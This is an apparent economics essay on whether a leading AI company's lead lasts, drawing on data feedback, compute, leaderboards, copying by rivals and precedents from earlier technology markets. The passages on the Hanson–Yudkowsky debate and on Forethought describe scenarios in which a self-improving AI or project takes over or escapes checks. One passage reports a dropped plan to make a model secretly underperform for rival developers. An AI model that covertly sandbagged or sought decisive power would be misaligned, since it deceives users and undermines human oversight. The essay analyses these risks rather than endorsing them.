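Companies can also improve through practice, as when a factory's costs fall with each unit it makes. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two sellers with different products and falling costs who compete for one buyer after another. If the sellers care either very little or very much about future profits, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and a larger lead raises its chances further. The paper also gives examples between these two extremes where neither is true.

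The seller that is behind sometimes has more to gain from the next sale. Suppose a seller's cost stops falling after two sales, and A has made two while B has made one. Another sale would permanently lower B's cost but not A's. B therefore has a reason to sell at a loss, while A would do so only to keep B from reaching that lower cost.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, ask whether the leader or the laggard works harder to improve. They find that the gap between the two companies tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff.

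Suppose companies A and B each earn $30 million a year when they are level, but A earns $100 million and B earns nothing when A has a wide lead. If A is slightly ahead, a wide lead would earn it $70 million a year more than being level, while B would lose only $30 million, so A will probably spend more and pull away. The $40 million difference between their stakes equals the increase in their combined profits, from $60 million when they are level to $100 million when A has a wide lead.

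This effect is much weaker when buyers' tastes differ. In Hotelling's model with t (the strength of taste differences) at $10, doubling A's edge from $1 to $2 raises combined profit per customer only from $10.01 to $10.04, before fixed costs. If all buyers have the same tastes, the same change raises combined profit from $1 to $2.

The cost of effort also matters, because the gap tends to move toward sizes at which the companies can put in less effort. In some of the equilibria that Budd and colleagues simulate, the laggard works harder even though every other effect favors the leader.

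### Learning from customers

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) describes two ways a company can use what it learns from its customers. Google Maps learns across users, since data from each driver improves the traffic predictions for everyone. A Nest thermostat learns within a single household, which gives that household a reason to keep it but does little for a new customer.

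Buyers in the model all have the same tastes, so one company makes every sale and keeps improving, while its rival learns nothing. If both companies learn equally well from data, the one with more data wins unless its rival's underlying product is sufficiently better. But a newcomer that learns more from the same data may win despite starting behind.

For example, suppose an incumbent's data add $10 to its product's value and can't add any more. A newcomer with no data gains $3 of value from each period of sales, up to a total of $12. To win every customer immediately, it has to lose $10 per customer in the first period, then $7, $4 and $1, after which it earns $2 per customer in every later period. The early losses are worth taking if a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today, but not if it is worth 90 cents. The incumbent's data therefore protect it only against rivals that are too impatient,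 or too short of money, to take those losses.

When customers' tastes differ, some choose B, and B learns from them. Suppose more data stops helping after 100 million conversations, and A has 52 million a month to B's 48 million. A reaches that limit about five days before B.

Extra data often bring smaller and smaller improvements, even without a fixed limit. If a company estimates from customer ratings how often people like a certain kind of answer, quadrupling the number of ratings halves the typical error. Going from 1,000 ratings to 4,000 cuts the error from about 1.6 percentage points to 0.8. Going from 1 million to 4 million cuts it from 0.05 to 0.025, which customers would not notice. Extra data can still help substantially with rare requests, because even a large company may have few examples of them.

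Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study of search engines by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that results improve with more data on past searches and that personal information is especially valuable. But in a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

### User data in AI

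In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) expects a self-reinforcing loop in AI. A company with more data builds a better system, which attracts more users, who generate more data. Hovenkamp adds that data from one product often improve a company's other AI products too, so the loop could also extend the company's lead to new markets.

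The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers can buy training data or get them free. Such data help a newcomer train its first model, but they don't show how millions of customers reacted to the model's answers. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling this kind of feedback, more than from owning a large stock of data. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, might fill part of the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly used them to train its R1 model, but Corrigan thinks it is unclear how well they can replace data from people.

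So far the loop looks weak among general chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports average satisfaction between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5 for users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Yet ChatGPT's app had more than 150 times as many daily users as Claude's in December 2025. The satisfaction ratings may understate differences in quality, because people choose their own assistant and unhappy users leave. Arena's blind votes avoid that problem, and in March 2026 Anthropic ranked slightly ahead of OpenAI in them, despite having a far smaller consumer audience.

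A loop may still exist within particular uses. In the same survey, Claude had the highest satisfaction for technical tasks, and 31 percent of its users were developers. Their use might be making Claude better at code, or they might have picked it because it was already better. Such a loop, if it exists, would push companies into different specialities and make any one company less likely to dominate the whole market.

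### Memory and custom tools

An AI assistant that remembers a customer's preferences and projects becomes harder to leave. Corrigan expects people to switch less as their assistants adapt to them. Businesses have further reasons not to switch. They tend to prefer AI tools that work smoothly with their existing cloud provider, and moving to another cloud can mean retraining staff and rebuilding software.

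Tools and contracts also make a model hard to replace with an equally good one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a working service includes tools, security commitments and support. A rival that publishes its model's parameters gives customers none of these.

Some of the information an assistant has about its user, such as the kinds of answers the user prefers, is easy to replace. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, a system that learned from 40 of a user's choices got 58 percent of the benefit of having complete information about that user's preferences. A user could also describe those preferences to a new assistant in a few sentences. But the simulations covered only preferences about answers, and a record of two years' work on a project would take much longer to rebuild.

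Memory also protects B. If a year of accumulated memory is worth $5 to each user, a $1 edge won't win over B's existing customers. New users have no memory to lose, so they will still choose whichever product suits them best. Memory therefore tends to preserve existing market shares, and it favors A mainly if A is ahead while most people are choosing their first assistant.

Memory could have a larger effect when combined with learning across users. Hagiu and Wright show that the two together create a true network effect, even if the product is free and nothing else prevents switching. A customer who expects most people to choose product A also expects it to improve faster, and knows that leaving product B later would mean losing a personal history. It therefore makes sense to choose A at the start, even if B is slightly better today. AI assistants can learn in both ways, so this may be the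 strongest theoretical argument that a lead in the consumer market feeds on itself.

### Revenue and computing power

A better model brings in more revenue, which can pay for more computing power to build an even better model. This loop doesn't depend on customers' data or habits. Pejic's prediction that only Anthropic and Google will stay at the frontier is based on it.

Suppose companies A and B spend the same share of revenue on computing power, and their models differ in quality only because one has more computing power. If A has 10 percent more than B, its lead grows only if it also earns over 10 percent more revenue. If it earns 5 percent more, it can buy only 5 percent more computing power than B in the next round, and the lead shrinks. If it earns 12 percent more, the lead grows, but at that rate A still needs about 18 rounds to reach 90 percent of the two companies' combined revenue.

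A real leader may do better than this, because investors offer it better terms. Large data centers also take time to build, so a leader can copy a rival's new technique and use it on a larger scale before the rival has the computing power to do so.

However, a company doesn't have to fund its computing power from its own revenue. Corrigan recounts that ChatGPT cost an estimated $700,000 a day to run in its early months, when OpenAI had almost no income. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits, in return for an exclusive license to OpenAI's models and a large share of its future profits. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) considers such deals an efficient division of labor, in which large platforms supply independent developers with money and computing power. Corrigan worries that the deals make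 developers dependent on the platforms. Either way, the deals let a company with little revenue keep up for a while.

Investors can also strengthen a lead. Like the buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model, they may support the company they expect to win, and their money may then make it win.

Heavy spending on computing power hasn't reliably put companies among the leaders. Meta's social media profits helped it spend about $27 billion on data centers in 2024, but it wasn't among the four leading companies on Arena in March 2026. ChatGPT's dominance of app revenue also didn't keep OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in total revenue. But Anthropic's strength is mostly with businesses, so this shows only that a lead in one part of the market didn't carry over to the rest.

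### Measuring r and c

The spread in the top four's ratings on Arena narrowed from 54 points to 22 in sixteen months, which fits the gap model if c exceeded r by between 5 and 6 percentage points a month. But two dates are too few to establish a trend, and AI that speeds up its own developers' research could raise r. Ratings also don't measure the part of a lead that comes from memory, tools and contracts.

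A shrinking gap shows that c is larger than r, but not how large either one is. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tests for one sign of catch-up, whether developers improve most in the areas where they trail. Measuring reinforcement requires changing one source of it at a time. A company could train the same model twice, once with all its customers' feedback and once with a random half, and see whether customers can tell the two apart. It could also let a random group of users take their stored memory to a rival and count how many more of them leave than other users.

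Revenue is harder to test, because a company with a better model usually attracts more money as well. Delays in building data centers would help test it, since a late chip delivery or a slow power connection has little to do with how good a company's model is. If companies that lost 10 percent of their planned computing power this way then lost more than 10 percent of their revenue relative to rivals, the loop would be strong enough to widen a lead. If they lost only 2 or 3 percent, A would need some other advantage to keep pulling away.

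## Whether rivals catch up, and what changes when AI does the research

However a leader gets ahead, rivals can shrink its lead by copying it. A company that is behind in AI can, for example, read the leader's research, hire its staff, build on open-weight models, train its own model on answers from the leader's model, or steal the leader's model.

### What a leader can keep from imitators

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, argues that patents give AI companies little protection. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper that anyone could download. Companies patent related inventions, but patent offices work slowly compared with AI research, and many ideas in the field may be too abstract to patent.

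Engineers who have trained many models develop a feel for preparing data and choosing settings that they couldn't get from papers or textbooks. Azoulay and colleagues compare this craft to early genetic engineering, which spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it by working alongside the pioneers. A rival can avoid this delay by hiring people who already have the skill.

A leader can also keep its model's parameters, training data and training methods secret. Azoulay and colleagues first say that secrecy is unlikely to keep innovative newcomers out for long, but later conclude that pioneers have tight control over their knowledge. Both could be true if a secret lasts a year or two before departing staff take it elsewhere.

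An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model, but not necessarily the knowledge to make the next version. Azoulay and colleagues hoped that one "rogue" technology giant, perhaps Meta, would use openness as a weapon against the others. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by October 2026 the best open-weight model on an index of hacking skills came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The supply of open models therefore doesn't depend on Meta alone.

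Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Suppose B sends A's model a million questions, gets answers of 1,000 tokens each and pays $10 per million tokens. The answers cost B $10,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch. B can then train its own model to answer in the same way. Distillation helps B catch up with A but does little to help it get ahead, and it works only with models that A lets outsiders use. In a 2026 letter described in *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, technology companies asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction of a model.

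Theft of a model's parameters would close the gap at once. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) therefore treats good security as part of a country's lead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.)

Even a rival with equally good technology can fail to win customers. Azoulay and colleagues expect a highly concentrated market because a few companies control the complementary assets, the other things a company needs to turn an invention into sales. They list six for AI: computing facilities, the capacity to run models for customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and data from users. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after the formulation patents expired. But they share that market, and Azoulay and colleagues likewise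 predict a handful of large AI companies rather than one.

### Evidence that followers catch up

The most detailed evidence on whether rivals catch up comes from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, a November 2026 paper by Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen. They tracked Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, focusing on eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

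For each new model, the researchers compared the developer's improvement in each category with how far the developer had been behind its best rival. For every extra 10 points a developer had been behind, its new model improved by an additional 4.8 points. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. It was strongest among weaker models, so it is less informative about the race between the top few companies.

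The estimate compares a developer with its own average in the same category, so it shows that a developer that has fallen further behind than usual tends to recover. It doesn't show that half of every gap disappears with each release, and a company could recover in this way and still trail by 20 points on average for years. Luck may also contribute, since a rating that is low by chance will usually rise next time, but Raman and colleagues checked this and concluded that noise alone couldn't explain the pattern.

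The gaps between models shrank too. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent, its margin over the 20th by 61 percent and its margin over the 50th by 66 percent. A longer list of models could explain some of this, because the tenth best of 400 is closer to the top than the tenth best of 100. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4 times. (On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's answer 64 percent of the time.)

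Models that are equally good overall can still differ in what they do best. To isolate each developer's relative strengths and weaknesses, the researchers adjusted the ratings for the developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently stronger in creative writing than its overall rating would suggest, and Anthropic was consistently weaker in the English category. If each quarter were a coin toss, even one such streak among the 104 would be unlikely. Such streaks are more likely than in a coin toss, because a developer's best model often stays the same from one quarter to the next. The other 75 combinations switched between strength and weakness at least once, and relative strengths shrank later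 in the period.

Customers also spread their use more widely. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose by a factor of 2.7, and the effective number of models by a factor of 2.4. Raman and colleagues caution that OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and that they can't tell from their data whether leaderboards caused the convergence. Real gaps may also not appear in Arena's votes, because two models can give equally pleasing answers to everyday questions and still differ on difficult work.

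### Leads that last weeks

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which includes many harder tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. One point therefore equals about 26 days of progress.

In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. That lead is within the index's margin of error, often a point or two in each direction.

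In November Anthropic took a larger lead. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate, five points is more than four months of progress. About a week later, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists the two together at the top of the index.

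OpenAI's next model was almost ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so OpenAI didn't do four months of work in a week. Scores for released models can therefore overstate a company's lead just after it launches a model and understate it just before.

Leads on single tests can reverse just as fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that in mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, against about 75 percent for GPT-5.5. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on the same level.

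A company also drops down the ranking quickly if it stops releasing models. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models when Anthropic released it in November 2025. It has since fallen to 65th of 248, behind newer models including several of Anthropic's own (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.5*).

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge, because customers can use them for little more than the cost of running them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap has widened slightly.

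The lag is longer for some skills. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI later found a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *how far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests than developers of closed models do.

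At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close, but the lag is four months. The two measures differ partly because the lag is counted from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, and that model may have scored much higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 had 51 points, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

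By these estimates, a customer willing to wait three to ten months can get roughly the capability of today's best closed model without paying the company that made it.

### When a short lead becomes a large one

The strongest reply to all this evidence is that a lead of a few months might matter far more once AI does most of the research. If capability doubles every d months, a company that is L months ahead has

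2^(L/d)

times its rival's capability. "Capability" here means some quantity that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. heeki, in *moving faster than policy*, summarizes data from Anthropic in which the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone doubles every four months.

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
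| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.68 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.50 | 3.36 | 128 |

A three-month lead makes A's model 19 percent more capable than B's if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

The effect on sales depends on how much buyers value each doubling. Suppose each doubling is worth one taste unit in the logit model, and prices are equal. A's three-month lead then gives it 56 percent of the market if doubling takes a year, 68 percent if it takes four months, and 95 percent if it takes one month. The same three-month lead can therefore produce an almost even split or nearly complete dominance.

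But a takeover has to last three years, and capability that doubled every month for three years would grow to about 69 billion times its starting level. Shortages of chips, electricity or new ideas would probably slow it long before then. Suppose capability doubles monthly for only six months, then once a year. B has the same six months of fast growth, starting three months after A. By the time B's fast growth ends, A's advantage has fallen from eightfold back to 19 percent.

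A would therefore have to use its temporary advantage to gain something permanent. It might sign long contracts with most customers, buy up the available chips, or find a way to stop B's progress. Otherwise B, following the same path, would stay three months behind.

### Whether the gains stay inside one project

In the 2008 debate that produced Hanson's list of factors, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that AI could make technology advance much faster. They disagreed about whether the gains would go mostly to one project or spread to many.

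Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose an AI improves itself by one unit, which lets it find another k units of improvement, which lead to k² more, and so on. The improvements add up to 2 units if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the AI runs into some other limit. Yudkowsky thought an AI could pass this point and, in Hanson's summary, go from unnoticed to able to take over the world within a few weeks.

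A few weeks seemed long enough to Yudkowsky because computers are so fast. In one week, a processor running at 2 billion steps a second can perform about 10¹⁵ steps in sequence. He also argued that ten thousand people working for one year can't do what a hundred people could do in a hundred years. An AI that thinks much faster than people could therefore have a bigger effect than a much larger staff.

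He argued that the gains would stay in one project because AI systems were too different to trade what they learned. If two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, neither can simply copy the other's thoughts. An AI can also change its own code more easily than it can adapt the same change for an AI with a different design. By the time AIs could understand and use one another's improvements, they would be advanced enough to do AI research themselves, and one of them might already have pulled ahead.

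Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few. Once developers share standards, they can use one another's improvements. He also thought that an AI's power comes mostly from a large store of knowledge, its "content", and much less from its basic design. A large community can build that content together, so the whole AI sector could grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead.

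Hanson thought a single project would need a rapid series of powerful design insights to win. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but he thought even this would be nowhere near enough. In his view, most supposedly new designs in AI research rearranged a few old ideas.

Hanson's view of sharing has held up better than Yudkowsky's since 2008. Most leading language models use some version of the transformer, so one published improvement can help many companies. Distillation also lets one model learn from another's answers, though not directly from its internal concepts. Yudkowsky was closer to right on one point, because companies still train most new frontier models largely from raw data instead of importing what older models have learned.

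Hanson was wrong about where the content would come from. He put his hopes in projects such as Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand, and dismissed the idea of "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture" as fantasy. Today's models were built in roughly that way, though the raw data was largely human writing.

None of this fully tests Yudkowsky's claim about an AI that does its own research, because until recently people did nearly all AI research. Yudkowsky also warned that AIs could share improvements among themselves and still leave people behind. That could happen in a market with many AI companies, so Yudkowsky could be right about the danger even if Hanson is right about competition.

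### How much of the research AI does now

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's figures in heeki. Claude was still weaker than people at choosing which problems to work on, though Anthropic's data showed the gap narrowing. Checking Claude's work had also become a bottleneck.

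A research team that produces eight times as much code progresses less than eight times as fast, because coding is only part of its work. Suppose coding took half of the team's time and now goes eight times as fast, while planning experiments and waiting for results take as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 56, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the team would only double its speed. The calculation changes once AI also chooses the experiments and interprets the results.

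Current models can't replace a whole research staff. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees. But a model can speed up research a great deal without meeting that standard.

Progress appears to be accelerating. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2's record was above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that evaluators think Anthropic is now advancing twice as fast as before. Automated research could explain this, but so could more computing power. Bogaart and colleagues also report that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

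OpenAI accelerated too, which matters more for the question of takeover. It took the lead from Anthropic between June and September 2026, lost it in November and drew level about a week later. If automated research were helping only the leader, OpenAI should have fallen further behind during the year.

That balance could change if computing power replaces staff as the main limit on research. A company with twice as much computing power could then run twice as many AI researchers. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Automated research might therefore widen the gap between countries, even if several American companies remain close rivals.

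Leaders can also decide who gets to use their best research tools. Linford's quantum proof came from an outside research system that ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, so people outside a company can sometimes use such models. But in June 2026 Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 secretly perform worse for people who tried to use it to develop competing AI. It dropped the plan, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. If every leading company withheld its best model from rivals, gains would spread more slowly.

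### Keeping rivals within reach

Forethought warns that a project that automates its research might improve so fast that nobody could resist it, which would give it nearly all power. Forethought thinks governments could greatly reduce this risk by supervising how the leader trains and uses its models, and by requiring it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best.

Governments could also make the leader sell rivals the parameters of its older models. Forethought suggests including any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as the leader's best, where "effective" means adjusted for better algorithms. If the effective computing power behind the best models grows tenfold in a year, rivals can buy a model about a year old, and if it grows tenfold in a month, one about a month old. The rule would therefore allow a shorter lead as progress sped up, which is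 when a lead of a few months would matter most.

Enforcing such rules is the difficult part. Forethought opposes merging all Western projects into one partly because a single project might ignore checks on its power once it became strong enough. A private company with a decisive lead might do the same, so governments would need to set the rules before anyone gained such a lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei suggested slowing the cycle by having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If each generation doubles capability and takes 30 days, a three-month lead makes A's model eight times as capable as B's. With a 90-day wait, each generation takes 120 days, and the same lead makes A's model 1.7 times as capable.

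If every company has to wait equally long, the leader stays just as far ahead in time, but its lead in capability is much smaller. Rivals also get more time to copy the leader, although the leader gets the same time to make improvements that don't need the new model. A law that covered only American companies would give foreign ones a chance to catch up or move ahead.

### What would settle the dispute

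Whether a leading company, A, stays ahead of a rival, B, depends mainly on how much faster A can do research with its own best model than with the best one B can use. If A works 5 percent faster than B, it gains 0.6 months of lead a year. If it works 50 percent faster, it gains six months. If B can make up four months a year by copying, B catches up in the first case, while A's lead grows by two months a year in the second.

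A company could measure this by randomly assigning similar research projects to two groups of teams, one using its newest unreleased model and the other using the best model on sale from any rival. It would then compare how much each group's work improved the next model, rather than how many lines of code each group wrote, which is a poor measure of progress.

Measuring how fast rivals copy would require scores for unreleased models. Amodei's proposal includes placing evaluators inside the leading companies. They could test each company's best model every month and record how long each follower took to match the leader's earlier scores. If that delay stayed at a few months even after AI did most of the research, gains would be spreading much as Hanson expected. If it grew through several generations of models in a row, a short lead would be turning into a lasting one.

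## What happened in earlier technology markets

Companies have sold access to large language models for only a few years, too short a time to show whether a lead lasts. Older technology markets have decades of sales figures. For each market, it helps to ask how large the leader's edge was, whether buyers agreed on it, what kept them from switching, what share the leader got and how long it kept that share.

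### Web search

In 2000 many search engines still competed. *Monopoly Power on the Web*, which covered 19 of them that year, found high barriers to entry and concluded that some engines might dominate. Google later did, with about 90 percent of searches worldwide from 2009 to 2024, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Its share is smaller if the market is defined more broadly. The research firm eMarketer put Google's share of US search advertising revenue at about half in 2024, because it also counted the ads that Amazon shows to shoppers.

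Google's lead extends to most subjects people search for. *Market or Markets?* (2024) divided searches into 30 segments, and in 24 of them more than half of search sessions began with a Google product. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was the first to add chat based on a large language model, but early speculation that this would take users from Google did not come true.

Quality, habit and defaults could each explain why people stay with a search engine. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 1,461 desktop users in the United States, 96 percent of whom mostly used Google. They randomly assigned the Google users to groups and used a browser extension to record their searches for the next two months.

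| What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches at the end |
|---|---|
| Made no offer | about 1% |
| Asked people to choose a default search engine | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Offered money to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | about 40% |

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference, so the trouble of changing a setting can't be what keeps most users on Google. Trying Bing had a large effect, and 33 percent of those who switched for the money chose to keep it once the payments stopped. In an exit survey, 66 percent of the people who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Many Google users had apparently underrated Bing, which they hardly knew.

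Inattention explains part of the 40 percent in the last row. Of the people in that group who still used Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing.

Google users also differed widely in how much they cared which search engine they used. Offering them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31 percent, so nearly a third were close to indifferent. Offering $10 raised it to 64 percent, and $25 raised it only to 74 percent, so about a quarter wouldn't switch even for $25.

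Allcott and colleagues use these results to estimate what would happen if everyone knew both products, paid attention and could switch without effort. Bing's share against Google would rise from 11 to 24 percent. Google would still have 76 percent, so most of its share reflects what users prefer. Habit, defaults and mistaken beliefs raise Google's share from about three quarters of the market, which is a strong lead, to almost nine tenths, which is close to a takeover.

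Small differences in quality had much less effect than defaults. The researchers secretly reversed the order of the results on every page for some Bing users. Bing lost an estimated 3.4 percentage points of share, a loss small enough to be due to chance, though the true loss could be as high as 9 points. In their model, making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points. It would also cost consumers $73 each per year, because many would use a search engine they like less.

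The experiment also provides little evidence of a strong data loop. In a more speculative calculation, giving Bing all of Google's data on searches and clicks would raise the rate at which users click on a result only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

The experiment left out phones, and people who answer surveys for pay may switch for money more readily than others. Microsoft supplied some of the data. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

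### Personal computers and chip-printing machines

Microsoft's lead in operating systems began with a low price. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, buyers could get Microsoft's system for $40, or wait several months and pay $240 for a version of CP/M, the leading system of the time. Software companies then wrote for the system with the most users. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* cites the large number of programs for Microsoft's system as one reason for its commanding share.

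In 1999 the judge in the US government's case against Microsoft found that the company's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible computers had been above 90 percent every year for the previous decade. That is total dominance by any reasonable test, unless the market also includes Apple's computers, in which case the judge put Microsoft's share only at "well above" 80 percent. According to StatCounter, Windows still had about 90 percent of desktop web traffic in early 2013 and a little over 70 percent in 2024.

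In software, DOS replaced CP/M, and Windows later replaced DOS. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis cite both changes in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) as evidence that software leaders fall. CP/M's maker lost its market in the first change, but Microsoft sold both DOS and Windows, so it kept its lead through the second.

The Dutch company ASML has dominated its market more completely than Google or Microsoft. It is the only maker of machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Samsung and TSMC, two of the largest chipmakers, were using the machines in mass production by 2019, and ASML made every sale through 2025. Its lead was large, because its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on extreme ultraviolet and had no comparable machine. Both still sell machines that use older light sources.

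In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put about €1.4 billion into ASML's research and to buy shares in the company. These buyers preferred a single working supplier to the risk of having none, so Nadella's rule that corporate buyers won't tolerate a single winner doesn't hold here. The case fits Sutton's account of industries where research is very expensive and a single line of research serves every buyer.

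### Game consoles

Video game consoles have strong network effects, because buyers want the console with the most games and game makers want the console with the most buyers. Yet the market has stayed divided among several companies, and its leaders have changed.

Nintendo was dominant until Sony's PlayStation arrived in the mid-1990s. Sony asked game makers for half the royalty that Nintendo charged, and by June 1997 the PlayStation had 285 games to the Nintendo 64's 17, according to Chicago Booth. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2008), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, used data on these two consoles to measure how far network effects concentrate a market. (The final version appeared in 2010.)

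The researchers couldn't answer that question from the leader's market share alone, because one console would probably outsell the other even if buyers didn't care how many games each had. They built a model in which buyers look ahead to future games and prices, game makers follow the buyers, and the two console companies set prices with all this in mind. They estimated how much buyers valued games, simulated 25 months of competition 5,000 times, and then repeated the simulations with buyers who cared less about games.

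| Buyers' taste for games, compared with the estimate | Expected share of the larger console |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 59% |
| 75 percent | 55% |
| 100 percent | 83% |

Network effects thus add at least 23 percentage points to the leader's share, and nearly all of the increase comes between the last two rows. The usual leader also changes from Nintendo to Sony. The Nintendo 64 cost $122 to make and the PlayStation $147, and when consumers' taste for games was weaker, Nintendo's lower cost put it ahead in every simulation. When that taste was at full strength, Sony's larger supply of games mattered more, and Sony led in 84 percent of the simulations.

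Even when Dubé and colleagues gave both consoles identical costs and appeal, the larger one ended up with an expected share of 83 percent, because buyers chose the console they expected others to choose. This happened only if buyers were patient. The market tipped when they valued next month's games at 90 percent of this month's, but split almost evenly at 80 percent.

The real market was less lopsided than the simulated one. In the US data, Sony outsold Nintendo by almost 50 percent on average, a split of about 60 to 40. The researchers warn against using the model to explain what happened, since it leaves out falling production costs and lasting differences in buyers' tastes. The differences in taste probably matter more here, because a family that always prefers Nintendo's games will buy a Nintendo even when Sony is far ahead.

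Luck can also decide the winner. When Dubé and colleagues simulated two identical consoles, the one that buyers first expected to lead won only about 55 percent of the time. If a run of strong sales put the other console far enough ahead, buyers began to expect it to win instead.

A company can dominate one generation of game consoles and lose its lead in the next. Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, got about three quarters of its generation's sales worldwide. In the following generation, Nintendo's Wii got 37 percent, Sony's PlayStation 3 got 32 percent and Microsoft's Xbox 360 got 31 percent. Buyers had to choose again with each new generation, and by then their old games were worth less to them.

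Game makers also passed some of the leader's benefit to its rivals by releasing games on several consoles. Corts and Lederman point out that a company can spread the cost of a game over those consoles. When a company does this, a new PlayStation owner makes it more worthwhile to produce games that Xbox owners can also buy.

### Phones, cloud computing and ride-hailing

| Market | Shares (percent) | Concentration index | Effective number of sellers |
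|---|---|---|---|
| Consoles launched in 2005 and 2006, lifetime sales | Wii 37, PlayStation 3 32, Xbox 360 31 | 3,350 | 3.0 |
| Phone operating systems worldwide, 2024 | Android 72, Apple's iOS 28 | 5,970 | 1.7 |
| Cloud computing worldwide, late 2024 | Amazon 30, Microsoft 21, Google 12, many smaller sellers | about 1,500 | about 6.5 |
| US ride-hailing, March 2024 | Uber 76, Lyft 24 | 6,350 | 1.6 |

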